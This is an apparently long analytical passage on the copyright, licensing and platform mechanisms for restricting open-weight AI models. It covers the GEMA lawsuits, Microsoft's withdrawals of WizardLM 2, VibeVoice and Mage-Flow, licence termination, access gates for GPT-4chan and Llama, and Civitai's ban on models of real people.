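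In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple requests. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) records OpenAI's defence that its models reflect patterns from the whole training set and don't store particular texts. The court disagreed on 11 November. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025) explains that the court found two acts of reproduction, one in the model and one in the output. According to the law firm CMS, it didn't matter that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, since the model could produce them in recognisable form.

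OpenAI also relied on an exception in German law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The court held that the exception didn't cover lasting copies in a finished model. Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that this ruling stretches the idea of reproduction and undermines the exception, since some memorisation happens incidentally whenever a developer trains a model. The objection is serious in practice, because a developer who may lawfully copy works for training can't prevent the model from memorising a few of them. The developer would then lose the exception's protection once somebody found a prompt that made the model reproduce one.

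OpenAI has appealed, as cash.ch's *Deutsches Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* reports. The same Munich court went further in July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against the music generator Suno. DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* reproduces the court's summary. GEMA had entered the original lyrics, the title and a style for six well-known songs, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm, and Suno produced recognisable versions of the music. The judges thought the songs were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. They concluded that two versions of Suno's model contained the songs, and that storing those versions on servers in Germany infringed copyright. This judgment isn't final either.

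The English and German results conflict less than they seem to. Lemley and Cooper note that the judges considered different kinds of model and different evidence. GEMA could show that ChatGPT output the lyrics, whereas Getty had abandoned its claim about outputs before the judgment. An English judge who was shown Llama 3.1 70B reproducing *Harry Potter* might well decide differently from Justice Smith. But the two courts also seem to disagree about the law. The Munich judges thought it was enough that a work could be reproduced from the model, while Justice Smith looked for a stored copy.

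### What authors could have removed

If a model contains a copy of a novel, anyone who copies the model also copies the novel. Lemley and Cooper point out that this puts open-weight developers in a worse position than closed ones. A closed developer makes a limited number of copies for its own servers, while every download of an open-weight model creates another copy. A company that stored Llama 3.1 70B on its own machines could be infringing even if no employee asked the model about Harry Potter. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, but they think a strict reading of the law leads to that result.

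A publisher could then send a hub a takedown notice for a model that the developer itself couldn't get taken down. A permissive licence would be no defence, because Meta or Mistral can't license a novel it doesn't own. The publisher could also target derivatives, which may have memorised the same passages, though it would need to test them. Fine-tuning can make a model output memorised text that the original rarely produced.

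The developer could still argue that the copy was fair use, or too trivial to count as infringement. Two US courts found in 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, although one of them stressed how little evidence the plaintiffs had offered about lost sales. Neither court had to decide whether the finished weights contained copies. The Munich judges applied American law to Suno's training in the United States and found no fair use, because the model reproduced the songs in its output, but American courts needn't follow them.

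Even without a favourable ruling, a publisher that sincerely believed in its claim could send a takedown notice now. The notice would probably work best against mirrors and small derivatives, whose owners are unlikely to file a counter-notice. A large developer's official page would be much harder to take down, since the developer can afford a lawsuit.

Under copyright law, authors can ask a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of GPT models that incorporate its articles. Lemley and Cooper think judges have good reasons to refuse such requests. A milder remedy would be to remove only the memorised works, but they think it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to remove them completely from an existing model.

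Authors' copyright claims are a poor way to control dangerous models because they depend on what a model has memorised, which is unrelated to the harm it can do. Authors could easily bring a claim against a harmless model that recites song lyrics, but might have no claim against a model built to write malware.

The table lists the possible claims. Trade secrecy is missing because it ends with publication.

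| Who could send a notice | Theory | Jurisdiction | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights are its original work | United States | No ruling on weights; the human authorship rule counts against it |
| Developer | Someone copied its code or documentation | United States, EU, UK | Well established, but doesn't cover the weights |
| Developer based in the EU | The weights are a protected database | EU | Untested for weights; earlier case law on created data counts against it |
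| Developer | The weights are a computer-generated work | UK | Untested for weights |
| Author or publisher | The weights contain a copy of a particular work | United States | Undecided; the Copyright Office supports it in a pre-publication report |
| Author or publisher | The model is a derivative work of everything in its training data | United States | Judges dismissed it in *Kadrey* and *Andersen* |
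| Songwriters or their collecting society | The model has memorised lyrics or music | Germany | Two wins in the same Munich court against companies that ran the models; neither is final |
| Photographer or photo agency | The model is an infringing copy | England | Failed in the High Court in 2025; appeal heard or due in 2026 |

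## Microsoft's withdrawals of WizardLM 2, VibeVoice and Mage-Flow

A developer can delete its own download page even if it has no copyright in the weights. Microsoft has done this with three open-weight models since April 2024, each time less than two weeks after the release. By then other people had copies, which they reposted or left online. Microsoft removed different parts of the three models and gave less explanation each time.

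| | WizardLM 2 | VibeVoice | Mage-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Writes text | Reads a script aloud | Generates and edits images |
| Release | 15 or 16 April 2024 | 25 August 2025 | 22 July 2026 |
| Withdrawal | Within hours | 4–5 September 2025 | About 29 July 2026 |
| What Microsoft removed | The weights and the announcement | The code and the larger version's weights | The weights |
| What Microsoft left online | Apparently nothing | The smaller version's weights | The code |
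| Stated reason | The team had missed a required test | Uses "inconsistent with the stated intent" | None known |

### WizardLM 2 and the missed test

WizardLM 2 was a family of language models from a China-based team at Microsoft Research Asia. The team made one of them by fine-tuning Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral 8x22B. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which quotes a report by The Information, dates the release to Tuesday 16 April 2024. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, a post by a company that hosted the model, dates it to Monday 15 April. The time difference between China and the United States may explain the discrepancy.

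Microsoft deleted WizardLM 2 within hours. In an apology on X, which Android Authority reproduced, the team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check on how readily a model produces offensive or otherwise harmful text. The team said it had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure. According to an employee quoted in the report on Slashdot, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication, and tests whether it can, for example, create violent or disturbing content. Going by the team's explanation, Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2 because of the missed test and had not found anything wrong with the model.

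Several people had downloaded WizardLM 2 before Microsoft deleted it, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The article concluded that nobody could effectively remove the model from the internet anymore. Microsoft declined to comment.

OctoAI began hosting WizardLM 2 almost as soon as it came out. After Microsoft withdrew the model, OctoAI kept offering it as an experimental service called "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", a name that mentioned neither WizardLM nor Microsoft. Although OctoAI had no part in the release, it ran the kind of toxicity tests that the WizardLM team had skipped and published the results. In the same week, Mistral released its own instruction-following version of Mixtral 8x22B, a close relative that people could use if they couldn't find WizardLM 2.

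When it withdrew WizardLM 2, the team also made all its earlier models and datasets on Hugging Face private, though they had nothing to do with the missed test. This threatened to break demos that loaded them. The earlier models had more than 100,000 downloads a month in total. Some of them later came back. The team had promised to re-release WizardLM 2 as soon as it finished the test, but apparently had not done so by about the end of 2024. The WizardLM Team page on Hugging Face then listed ten models, none updated since January, three months before WizardLM 2 came out.

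### VibeVoice and its missing code

VibeVoice can produce up to 90 minutes of speech at a time, with up to four speakers, and can imitate a real person from a recording of their voice. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later, the company announced on the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft gave no examples, but likely ones are impersonation, fraud and disinformation, which the same page warns are possible uses of realistic synthetic speech.

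Accounts date the removal to either 4 or 5 September, and both dates seem to be right. The repository had disappeared by 4 September, when users made a backup, and came back the next day with the notice but without the code.

Microsoft also removed the weights of the larger, better version. It still lists the smaller version, with 1.5 billion parameters, and links to its weights, although it has disabled the online demo. If the aim was to stop people cloning voices, these steps were not enough. A fraudster who wanted to imitate somebody's relative on the phone could still download the smaller version from Microsoft and take the code from the backup.

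Removing the code would have been a bigger obstacle if nobody had saved a copy. VibeVoice has an unusual design: a language model follows the text and the flow of the dialogue, and a second component generates the sound. It represents speech in only 7.5 steps per second, so 90 minutes take about 40,000 steps, which the model can handle in one pass. General-purpose software probably couldn't have run such a model without extra work, so the weights alone would have been of little use to most users. A skilled engineer could have rewritten the code from Microsoft's technical report, but the backup made that unnecessary.

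Microsoft seems to have thought of the removal as temporary at first. In an earlier version of its notice, which survives in another user's copy of the repository, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had "disabled this repo until we are confident" about how people would use it. The later version says that Microsoft has removed the code and doesn't include this condition. The company had also been planning to sell or offer the model more widely. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Foundry* (2025), a round-up of August's additions to its cloud AI service, lists VibeVoice as "coming soon".

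Other models kept the VibeVoice name. One of them, VibeVoice-ASR, became part of Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for running models, in March 2026, making it much easier to use. This did not reverse the withdrawal, because VibeVoice-ASR transcribes speech and cannot imitate anyone's voice.

### Mage-Flow and its mirrors

Microsoft released the image model Mage-Flow under the MIT licence on 22 July 2026, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). The model has 4 billion parameters and came in six versions, three for generating images from text and three for editing existing images. It needs 18 to 20 gigabytes of memory, so a single high-end consumer graphics card can run it. In tests reported in the developers' paper, *Mage-Flow* (2026), the fastest version scored 83.6 out of 100 for following short prompts. Qwen-Image, an open-weight model with five times as many parameters,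 scored 86.1.

People copied Mage-Flow from the start, with no sign that they expected it to disappear. One copy, *Mage Flow*, was on Hugging Face by 23 July. SceneWorks' *Mage-Flow*, a full 17.5-gigabyte copy, followed around 24 July. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow*, up by 26 July, repackaged the files for ComfyUI, a program many hobbyists use to generate images. Around 27 July another user copied the fastest version from Microsoft's page, and ChrisColeTech's *Mage-Flow* still offered it in early August.

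Microsoft's own page for one of the six versions, *Mage-Flow-Base*, was still online around 28 July. By the next day, Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reported that the official pages returned "not found" errors. Daily News is a small digest site and a weak source by itself, but M-vdBerg also states on the page for another mirror, *Mage-Flow*, that Microsoft's version is no longer on Hugging Face.

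Microsoft doesn't seem to have given a reason for the removal, and neither of these accounts includes one. A 20 August copy of Microsoft's code repository, *Mage*, still announced the July release and didn't mention the removal. The page for a sister model, Microsoft's *Mage-VL*, was still on the hub in late August. Mage-VL describes images and videos but can't make them, so the problem was probably specific to Mage-Flow. It could have been misuse of the editing versions or a skipped approval, as with WizardLM 2, but no public evidence points to either.

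With Mage-Flow, Microsoft removed the weights and left the code on GitHub, roughly the reverse of what it had done with the smaller VibeVoice. Removing the weights is in principle more effective, since programmers can rewrite missing code but nobody can recreate the exact weights, even by repeating the training from scratch. But users could still get the weights from mirrors, and M-vdBerg instructs them to get the code from Microsoft and the weights from the mirror.

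Converted versions also survived. *Mage Flow Components mlx* offers the main parts of the model in a format for Apple computers, compressed from about 9.2 gigabytes to as little as 2.9. Its maker recorded the identifier of the Microsoft revision it was converted from, which matches the last one on the official page for Mage-Flow-Base. The page for M-vdBerg's mirror lists digital fingerprints for the files but has an unfilled placeholder where the identifier of Microsoft's revision should be. It also gives a date of around 30 July, which is hard to reconcile with a report of the removal on 29 July. Users could compare the fingerprints with those of an older copy, such as SceneWorks', but can no longer check them against Microsoft's page.

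### Re-uploading under the MIT licence

M-vdBerg states the legal basis for the mirror: "Redistribution is done under the terms of the original MIT license". The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change, distribute and sell the licensed material if they pass on the copyright notice and licence text. No clause ends this permission when the developer takes down its own page, and Microsoft does not appear to have tried to revoke it.

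The condition is easy to meet. SceneWorks included a licence file of about one kilobyte, which the official page for Mage-Flow-Base lacked. M-vdBerg also kept Microsoft's original documentation, credited the authors and stressed that Microsoft had no connection with the mirror.

Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably doesn't cover model weights, in which case nobody needs a licence to copy them. Even if they are wrong, the MIT licence allows copying, so Microsoft would have had a poor case against a mirror of Mage-Flow. The VibeVoice backup depends more on its licence, because copyright does protect human-written code. Users defended the surviving copies by pointing out that Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence. WizardLM 2 is more complicated because it was derived from Mixtral 8x22B, so its uploaders depended on Mistral's terms as well as Microsoft's.

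Microsoft also restricted Mage-Flow outside the licence, stating in its repository that the models are for "research purposes only" and not for products or services. M-vdBerg writes that this restriction applies unchanged to the mirror. But the MIT licence expressly allows people to sell copies, so a court would probably read Microsoft's statement as advice about what the models are fit for. A company that ignored it would risk a poor product more than legal liability.

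M-vdBerg promises to take the mirror down if anyone with rights in the material asks, so a request from Microsoft would apparently have been enough to remove that copy, whatever the licence allows. The request would not have removed the other copies. OsGo's *Mage-Flow*, which includes the original documentation, was still up on 8 September, about six weeks after the withdrawal.

### What Microsoft gained

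Microsoft's clearest gain from the withdrawals was distance from the models. Once it had deleted WizardLM 2, it was no longer offering the public a model that its own safety board hadn't approved, and anyone who downloaded a copy after that got it from someone else. This has some value for Microsoft's reputation, even if it makes nobody safer. But the distance is limited, because the mirrors credit Microsoft and link to its papers, and a news report about a fraud committed with VibeVoice would presumably still name the company.

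Microsoft was also free to stop maintaining the models. Other people continued to improve them, and the maintainers of the VibeVoice backup added support for fine-tuning, which lets users adapt the model to a new voice. But Microsoft was the party most likely to add warnings or safeguards, and it had given up the page where it could have done so. M-vdBerg acknowledges that re-hosting Mage-Flow "adds no safety review".

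The third gain, a less obvious download path, had the most direct effect on access. Microsoft's software for Mage-Flow looks for the weights by name on Microsoft's Hugging Face page. After the withdrawal, earlier users could keep using their cached copies and might not have noticed. A new user who followed the original instructions would have got an error message, and would have had to find a mirror and replace "microsoft/Mage-Flow" with the mirror's name in one line of code. This is easy for a programmer, but some people who had copied the instructions without understanding them would have given up.

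Hobbyists who used ComfyUI hardly faced even that obstacle. In late August, a ComfyUI guide still linked to Microsoft's page, but the next line linked to Comfy-Org's repackaged files, so anyone who found the first link dead could try the second. It is hard to tell how many people used mirrors like this. Some mirrors may get little use, and OsGo's copy had only seven downloads in a month.

Microsoft deleted WizardLM 2 within hours, but people had already copied it, so acting faster could hardly have made the model much harder to get. Microsoft probably gained more control over voice cloning by changing what it released next. In December 2025 it published VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller speech model. In notes preserved in the copied repository, Microsoft explains that the voices come "in an embedded format", partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and that users who want a custom voice should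 contact the team. Users therefore choose from voices Microsoft has already converted into the model's internal form, and can't simply supply a recording of someone else. Somebody may find a way around this, and the older VibeVoice is still available. But every copy of the new model has the restriction, including copies on mirrors Microsoft doesn't know about.

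## Licence termination and access gates, from GPT-4chan to Llama

Microsoft released Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which has no clause for ending a user's permission to copy the model. Meta's Llama licence and Google's Gemma licence do have termination clauses, and a user whose licence is terminated has to delete the weights. To use such a clause, the developer needs to know who broke the terms and show that they had agreed to them. An access gate helps with both, but only for people who pass through it, and Meta's licence lets others host copies without a gate.

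### Five licences compared

Most popular open-weight models have permissive licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Apache 2.0 covered 223 of them and MIT another 63. Only 21.2% of the 500 referred to an acceptable use policy, a developer's list of forbidden uses.

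OpenRAIL is a family of use-restricted licences that Hugging Face has promoted. Gorwa and Veale explain in *Moderating model marketplaces* (2023) that a user loses permission to use the model if they, or anyone under their control, use it for a purpose the licence prohibits, such as predicting who will commit crimes. According to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024), the share of licensed models on Hugging Face with a licence of this type rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024, helped by the popularity of Stable Diffusion. These licences ranked only fourth by downloads.

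The table compares permissive licences and OpenRAIL with Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (last changed in April 2026).

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Llama 3.2 | Gemma | OpenRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for passing the model on | Include the copyright notice and licence | Include the licence and notices, and mark changed files | Include the agreement and a notice, and display "Built with Llama" | Include the agreement and a notice, and make the use restrictions enforceable | Pass on the use restrictions |
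| Forbidden uses | None | None | Illegal uses and those in Meta's policy | Illegal uses and those in Google's policy | Those listed in the licence |
| How permission ends | No clause | Copyright grant is irrevocable; patent grant ends if the user sues over patents in the work | Meta may terminate for any breach; ends automatically if the user sues over intellectual property in Llama | Google may terminate for any breach | A forbidden use ends it |
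| Duty to delete | No | No | Yes | Yes, including derivatives | Depends on the version |
| Right to restrict use remotely | No | No | No | Yes | In some versions, including Stable Diffusion's |

Under the Llama and Gemma terms, a breach doesn't end the licence by itself. The developer has to find out about it and then decide to terminate. An OpenRAIL licence ends automatically when someone puts the model to a forbidden use, so the developer doesn't have to terminate it, but this makes no practical difference until somebody notices the breach.

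Google's deletion clause covers more than Meta's. It applies to derivatives of Gemma, including models trained on Gemma's outputs to behave like Gemma. Meta's clause applies to the "Llama Materials", and under the same agreement users own the modifications they make. A fine-tuned Llama still consists largely of Meta's weights, so Meta could argue that the user must delete it too.

Google also reserves the right to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes someone is breaking the terms. But a Gemma model on a private computer has no connection to Google, so the clause is useful mainly where Google already has control, for example over customers who run Gemma on its cloud service.

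Another unusual term lets Google update its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* after a model's release. A use that was allowed when someone downloaded Gemma could therefore become a breach later, though a court might not hold users to a change that nobody told them about.

Meta used the same termination clause in its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that Meta edited the Llama 3 licence as recently as August 2026, but only to update web addresses. Both companies have released newer models under Apache 2.0, a licence they can't terminate in this way. Google used it for Gemma 4. Meta used it for Muse Glimmer in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the change as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". Many developers share his preference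 for simple terms, so a company that wants people to adopt its model has a commercial reason to give up the power to terminate.

### Whether a permissive licence can be withdrawn

A developer can always release its next version under stricter terms, but withdrawing permission from people who already have the current version is much harder. Apache 2.0 rules this out for anyone who complies with its terms. The MIT licence doesn't mention revocation, and lawyers disagree about whether it can be revoked.

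One view is that the MIT licence is a bare permission, which the owner can withdraw because they received nothing in return. The opposing view is that users give something in return by keeping the notices and spreading the work, so the licence is part of a bargain that the owner can't cancel alone. An American appeals court gave this view some support in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), when it recognised that people who share code under open licences can benefit economically even if nobody pays them. A company that built a product on an MIT-licensed model could also argue that it had reasonably relied on the permission, and that withdrawing it would be unfair.

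The second view seems more likely to win for a model that a company has advertised as free for anyone to use. Even if the first is right, the developer would probably have to tell users that it had revoked the licence, and it doesn't know who most of them are.

Some developers publish a model under a permissive licence and list forbidden uses in a separate policy. Alibaba does this with Qwen, which accounted for 19.2% of the models that Chae and colleagues examined, but the model pages don't mention the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that such a policy conflicts with Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights and sets out all the conditions for redistribution. Someone who used Qwen for a purpose Alibaba forbids would therefore probably keep their licence.

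### One broken licence and one mirror

A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise stop. A contract is an exchange of promises that binds only those who agreed to it. The Llama agreement is meant to be both. The difference matters when someone passes on a copy of the model, because the recipient may not have agreed to the contract.

Suppose Ana clicks "I Accept" on Meta's page and downloads Llama 3.2. She uploads a mirror with all the required notices, and Ben downloads the model from it. Ana then uses her copy to write scam emails. Meta finds out and terminates her licence.

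Ana has broken a contract because the agreement required her to obey the law. A California court could order her to stop using Llama and delete it. It could also award damages, but Meta would struggle to show a financial loss because it gave the model away.

Copyright would give Meta stronger remedies, including the destruction of copies, if it could prove that it owns a copyright in the weights. But the scam emails alone might not be enough for a copyright claim. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California decided that people who used bots in an online game against the game's rules had broken a contract but had not infringed copyright, because running a bot didn't violate any of the rights that copyright gives an owner. Writing a scam email with Llama probably doesn't either. But loading the model into memory makes a copy, and Ana has no permission to do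 that once Meta has terminated the licence. Termination could therefore give Meta a copyright claim where it previously had only a weak contract claim.

Ben's position depends on whether he accepted Meta's licence. Under its terms, anyone who uses Llama accepts the agreement, even without clicking. If Ben saw the licence file on Ana's mirror, a court might find that he had accepted. He would then have his own licence from Meta, and terminating Ana's would not affect it. Meta could terminate Ben's only if he broke the terms himself.

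If Ana had left out the licence file, Ben could say that he never agreed to Meta's terms. That would defeat a contract claim, but it would also leave him without permission to copy the model. Meta could then sue him for infringement if copyright protects the weights. If it doesn't, he would owe Meta nothing, and a court would have no obvious basis for ordering him to delete his copy.

A court order against Ana wouldn't normally solve this problem, because American injunctions bind only the parties to a case and people who knowingly act with them, and Ben is neither. Google tried to cover people in his position by defining Gemma as the listed weights "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". This definition prevents someone from claiming that a mirrored copy isn't Gemma, but it can't bind them to a contract they have never seen.

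### Enforcement by Hugging Face

Chae and colleagues point out that developers often have no practical way to detect a licence breach on someone else's computer. A hub, however, can see which files it hosts. It can remove a model without proving that anyone owns a copyright, because uploaders have agreed to the hub's rules. Hugging Face's rules forbid content that violates "an applicable License", and the company has enforced this rule.

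In August 2023, Hugging Face received a request to remove a model that imitated the singing voice of Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Someone had made the model with an open-source voice conversion project whose licence banned "religious and political activities". Hugging Face staff decided that the model was political and removed it for breaking that licence. The company hid part of the request at first, but attributed it to the rightsholder after journalists reported on the case. Gorwa and Veale, who documented the removal, could not tell whether the Chinese government had been involved. They note that GitHub had apparently refused to remove similar Xi voice models worldwide in 2021, when the request cited Chinese law rather than a licence.

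The Xi case shows that a use restriction can be enforced without a lawsuit, and against a model that isn't dangerous. Hugging Face lets uploaders choose any licence, so its staff may have to interpret whatever restrictions a component's author chose. For example, the licence of Falcon 180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi, prohibits harming "living beings", which read literally would rule out advice on pest control.

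### How restrictive terms get lost

Even if Ana includes the licence, Ben might not see it, because someone between them may have dropped it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces licences from models on Hugging Face to their derivatives and finds a drift toward looser terms. Some models with a non-commercial licence have derivatives labelled MIT, which allows people to sell them. The documentation also gets shorter with each generation, and more of it is automatically generated. Many uploaders may therefore lose the terms through carelessness. Others never state any terms. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) found that 65% of model repositories on Hugging Face had no licence.

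Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) report the largest figures, in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned any of about 9,100 popular models, checked that each program ran the model it mentioned, and compared the two licences. They could identify both licences for 362,424 links between a model and a program, and the licences conflicted in 35.5% of these. Among programs that used a model with a machine-learning licence (the category that includes use-restricted licences such as OpenRAIL), only 0.4% had a licence of the same kind.

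This probably overstates how often people break the terms. A program typically loads a model by name from Hugging Face and doesn't contain the weights, so a programmer who puts an MIT licence on their own code isn't necessarily claiming that the model is under MIT too. Jewitt and colleagues count such a link as a conflict because they read machine-learning licences as requiring an application to include the original terms. When they instead applied a European Commission compatibility table that doesn't account for use restrictions, the conflict rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2%.

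But even if few of these programmers broke a licence, someone who finds a model through their code sees only the permissive terms, which weakens any contract claim against that person. An uploader who labels a Llama derivative "MIT" can't give away Meta's rights, and Meta could terminate the uploader's licence for leaving out the agreement. But people who downloaded the derivative could still truthfully say they had never seen Meta's terms.

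### What a gate checks

Anyone who passes through a gate can't use this excuse. On Hugging Face, a model's owner can require users to log in, accept the terms and share their username and email address before downloading. With automatic approval, the download opens as soon as the user agrees. With manual approval, the owner decides on each request and may first ask about the user's employer or plans. In both cases access belongs to one account, and a program that downloads the files must supply that account's token, a kind of password.

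The hub doesn't check the answers. Anyone with a working email address can pass an automatic gate under a false name. With manual approval, strictness depends on the reviewer, who usually has little information beyond the applicant's own claims.

Even a gate with weak checks can make a licence easier to enforce, because American courts readily enforce terms that a user had to click to accept but are sceptical of terms that were merely available on a website. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded free software from a page where they would have seen a reference to the licence only by scrolling past the download button. The court held that they hadn't agreed to it. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a link to the terms on every page of a website wasn't enough either. An ungated model page with a licence file among its downloads looks similar to the page in *Specht*, so a court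 might not enforce the licence.

A gate also gives the developer a record of which account accepted the terms, and when. If Meta wanted to sue Ana, it could use that record to help identify her. Meta could also email everyone on the list about a fault in the model, which Microsoft couldn't do for the people who had copied Mage-Flow.

### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face first used its access gate on a model that people had already been downloading for days. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher and YouTuber, released GPT-4chan, which he had made by fine-tuning the open-weight language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. As a result, it readily produced racist and antisemitic text. Before the release, Kilcher had used bots running the model to post more than 30,000 messages on the board.

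In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on GPT-4chan's Hugging Face page, the user KCramer asked Kilcher why he had thought posting the model was a good idea. Other users wanted Hugging Face to restrict access. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, replied that the experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate", but that researchers could learn something from the model. He said Hugging Face would keep it online as long as the page carried a warning about its problems and the browser demo stayed off. He added that a gating feature was in development.

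Several users found it unreasonable to leave the model open in the meantime. One pointed out that people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. Hugging Face rushed to finish the gate and switched it on for GPT-4chan, but soon disabled access altogether. The Gradient (2022) counted more than 1,400 downloads before the removal, so most of them probably preceded the gate.

The gate and the removal hindered at least one user, who wanted the model for research and wrote that they had clicked through the gate but still couldn't load the files. Another user replied with links to a mirror, which had the small files on GitHub and the weights on the Internet Archive. Other people posted copies elsewhere.

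A gate at the time of release would have had a better chance of working. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before he uploaded the model, but its gating feature wasn't ready. A Hugging Face employee later wrote that the company should probably have asked him to wait. As The Gradient points out, Kilcher could have restricted access without the feature. He was already asking researchers to contact him for the logs of his bots' conversations, and could have shared the weights the same way.

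### Llama's gate and its mirrors

Meta has gated its official Llama pages on Hugging Face from the start, so nobody could download the models there before access was restricted. But Hugging Face also hosts mirrors and compressed versions of Llama that anyone can download without filling in Meta's form.

Anyone who redistributes Llama 3.2 must include Meta's licence agreement, keep a notice and display "Built with Llama", but doesn't have to make the next person click through an access gate. One third-party compressed copy of Llama 2 on Hugging Face includes Meta's licence file, as Meta requires. Google's terms don't require a gate either, but they are a little stricter because anyone who passes Gemma on must put the use restrictions into an enforceable agreement.

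The mirrors undermine restrictions that depend on who the user is. According to a copy of the Llama 4 use policy in ScanCode LicenseDB, Meta doesn't grant rights in the model's multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text, to people who live in the European Union or companies based there. At a gate, Meta can ask applicants which country they are in and refuse some of them. An ungated mirror lets anyone download the model, including EU residents. They have no licence from Meta for these versions, but whether that has any legal effect again depends on whether copyright covers the weights.

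Meta could close this gap in future licences by banning redistribution or requiring every mirror to have a gate. It would then have a contract claim against anyone who had clicked "accept" and broken the rule. Either change would mostly burden ordinary developers who rely on compressed versions.

Gating a model after release can still help if few people have copied it. Suppose each person who downloads a model has a 0.5% chance of posting a public mirror, independently of the others. The chance that no mirror exists is then about 90% after 20 downloads, but below 1% after 1,000, roughly the number GPT-4chan had before its gate. The 0.5% is invented, and people are more likely to post mirrors when they expect a removal, but any plausible figure gives a similar pattern. A late gate is most useful in the first hours after release, or for a specialised model that hardly anyone has noticed.

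Adding a gate after release can also help if the developer is about to release a better version, because users who want it have a reason to accept the terms. How long this lasts depends on how many people want the model and whether those who get it share it. Meta's gate around the first LLaMA lasted about a week before the weights leaked.

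## Civitai's ban on models of real people and their move to Hugging Face

In May 2025 Civitai, the hub for image models, banned every model made to imitate a real person because it was losing the ability to take card payments. Before the models disappeared, users copied thousands of them to Hugging Face, with almost no indication of what they were.

### The models Civitai hosted

Most of these models were adapters, small files that work only with a base model such as Stable Diffusion and change what it draws. An adapter trained on photographs of an actress lets anyone who downloads it generate pictures of her in whatever scene they describe. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that training takes as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. They found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people,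 the great majority on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads in total since November 2022. Of the 2,000 models they examined closely, 96% were of women.

Civitai already banned sexual images of real people from its own pages, but it couldn't see what users generated on their own computers. It also encouraged users to make models of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) describes a "celebrity-creator leaderboard" on Civitai and reports that 15% of the site's adapters carried a tag for real people.

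### How payment processors forced the ban

Civitai sells memberships and an on-site currency that users spend on generating images, so it depends on card payment processors. These companies were putting pressure on Civitai before it banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that it responded by banning several kinds of sexual content, demonetising content that showed real people and making that content harder to find.

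This did not satisfy the processor. In the week of 19 May, Civitai announced that it would stop taking credit cards on Friday 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai banned models of real people the day before the cut-off. It called their removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be complete within the week, according to a copy of its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025). 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe.

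A payment processor can stop serving a customer without a copyright claim, a broken licence or a court order, and the customer has days to respond. Civitai's resulting ban covered family-friendly models as well as pornographic ones, and the deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin that someone might have wanted for satire.

Many users had moved their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site, but it came under the same pressure and in July "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models too, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment processors can only threaten sites that need their customers' money. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind such images, cites an estimate of over $36 million for the market in undressing apps. Processors therefore have leverage over those apps, but much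 less over volunteers who share files for free.

### Copying during the notice period

Civitai gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" to retrieve their models. This was fair to people who would otherwise have lost their work, but it also gave other users a deadline for copying the models. Users had begun organising on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first warned of policy changes, and the announcement sped them up. Some shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

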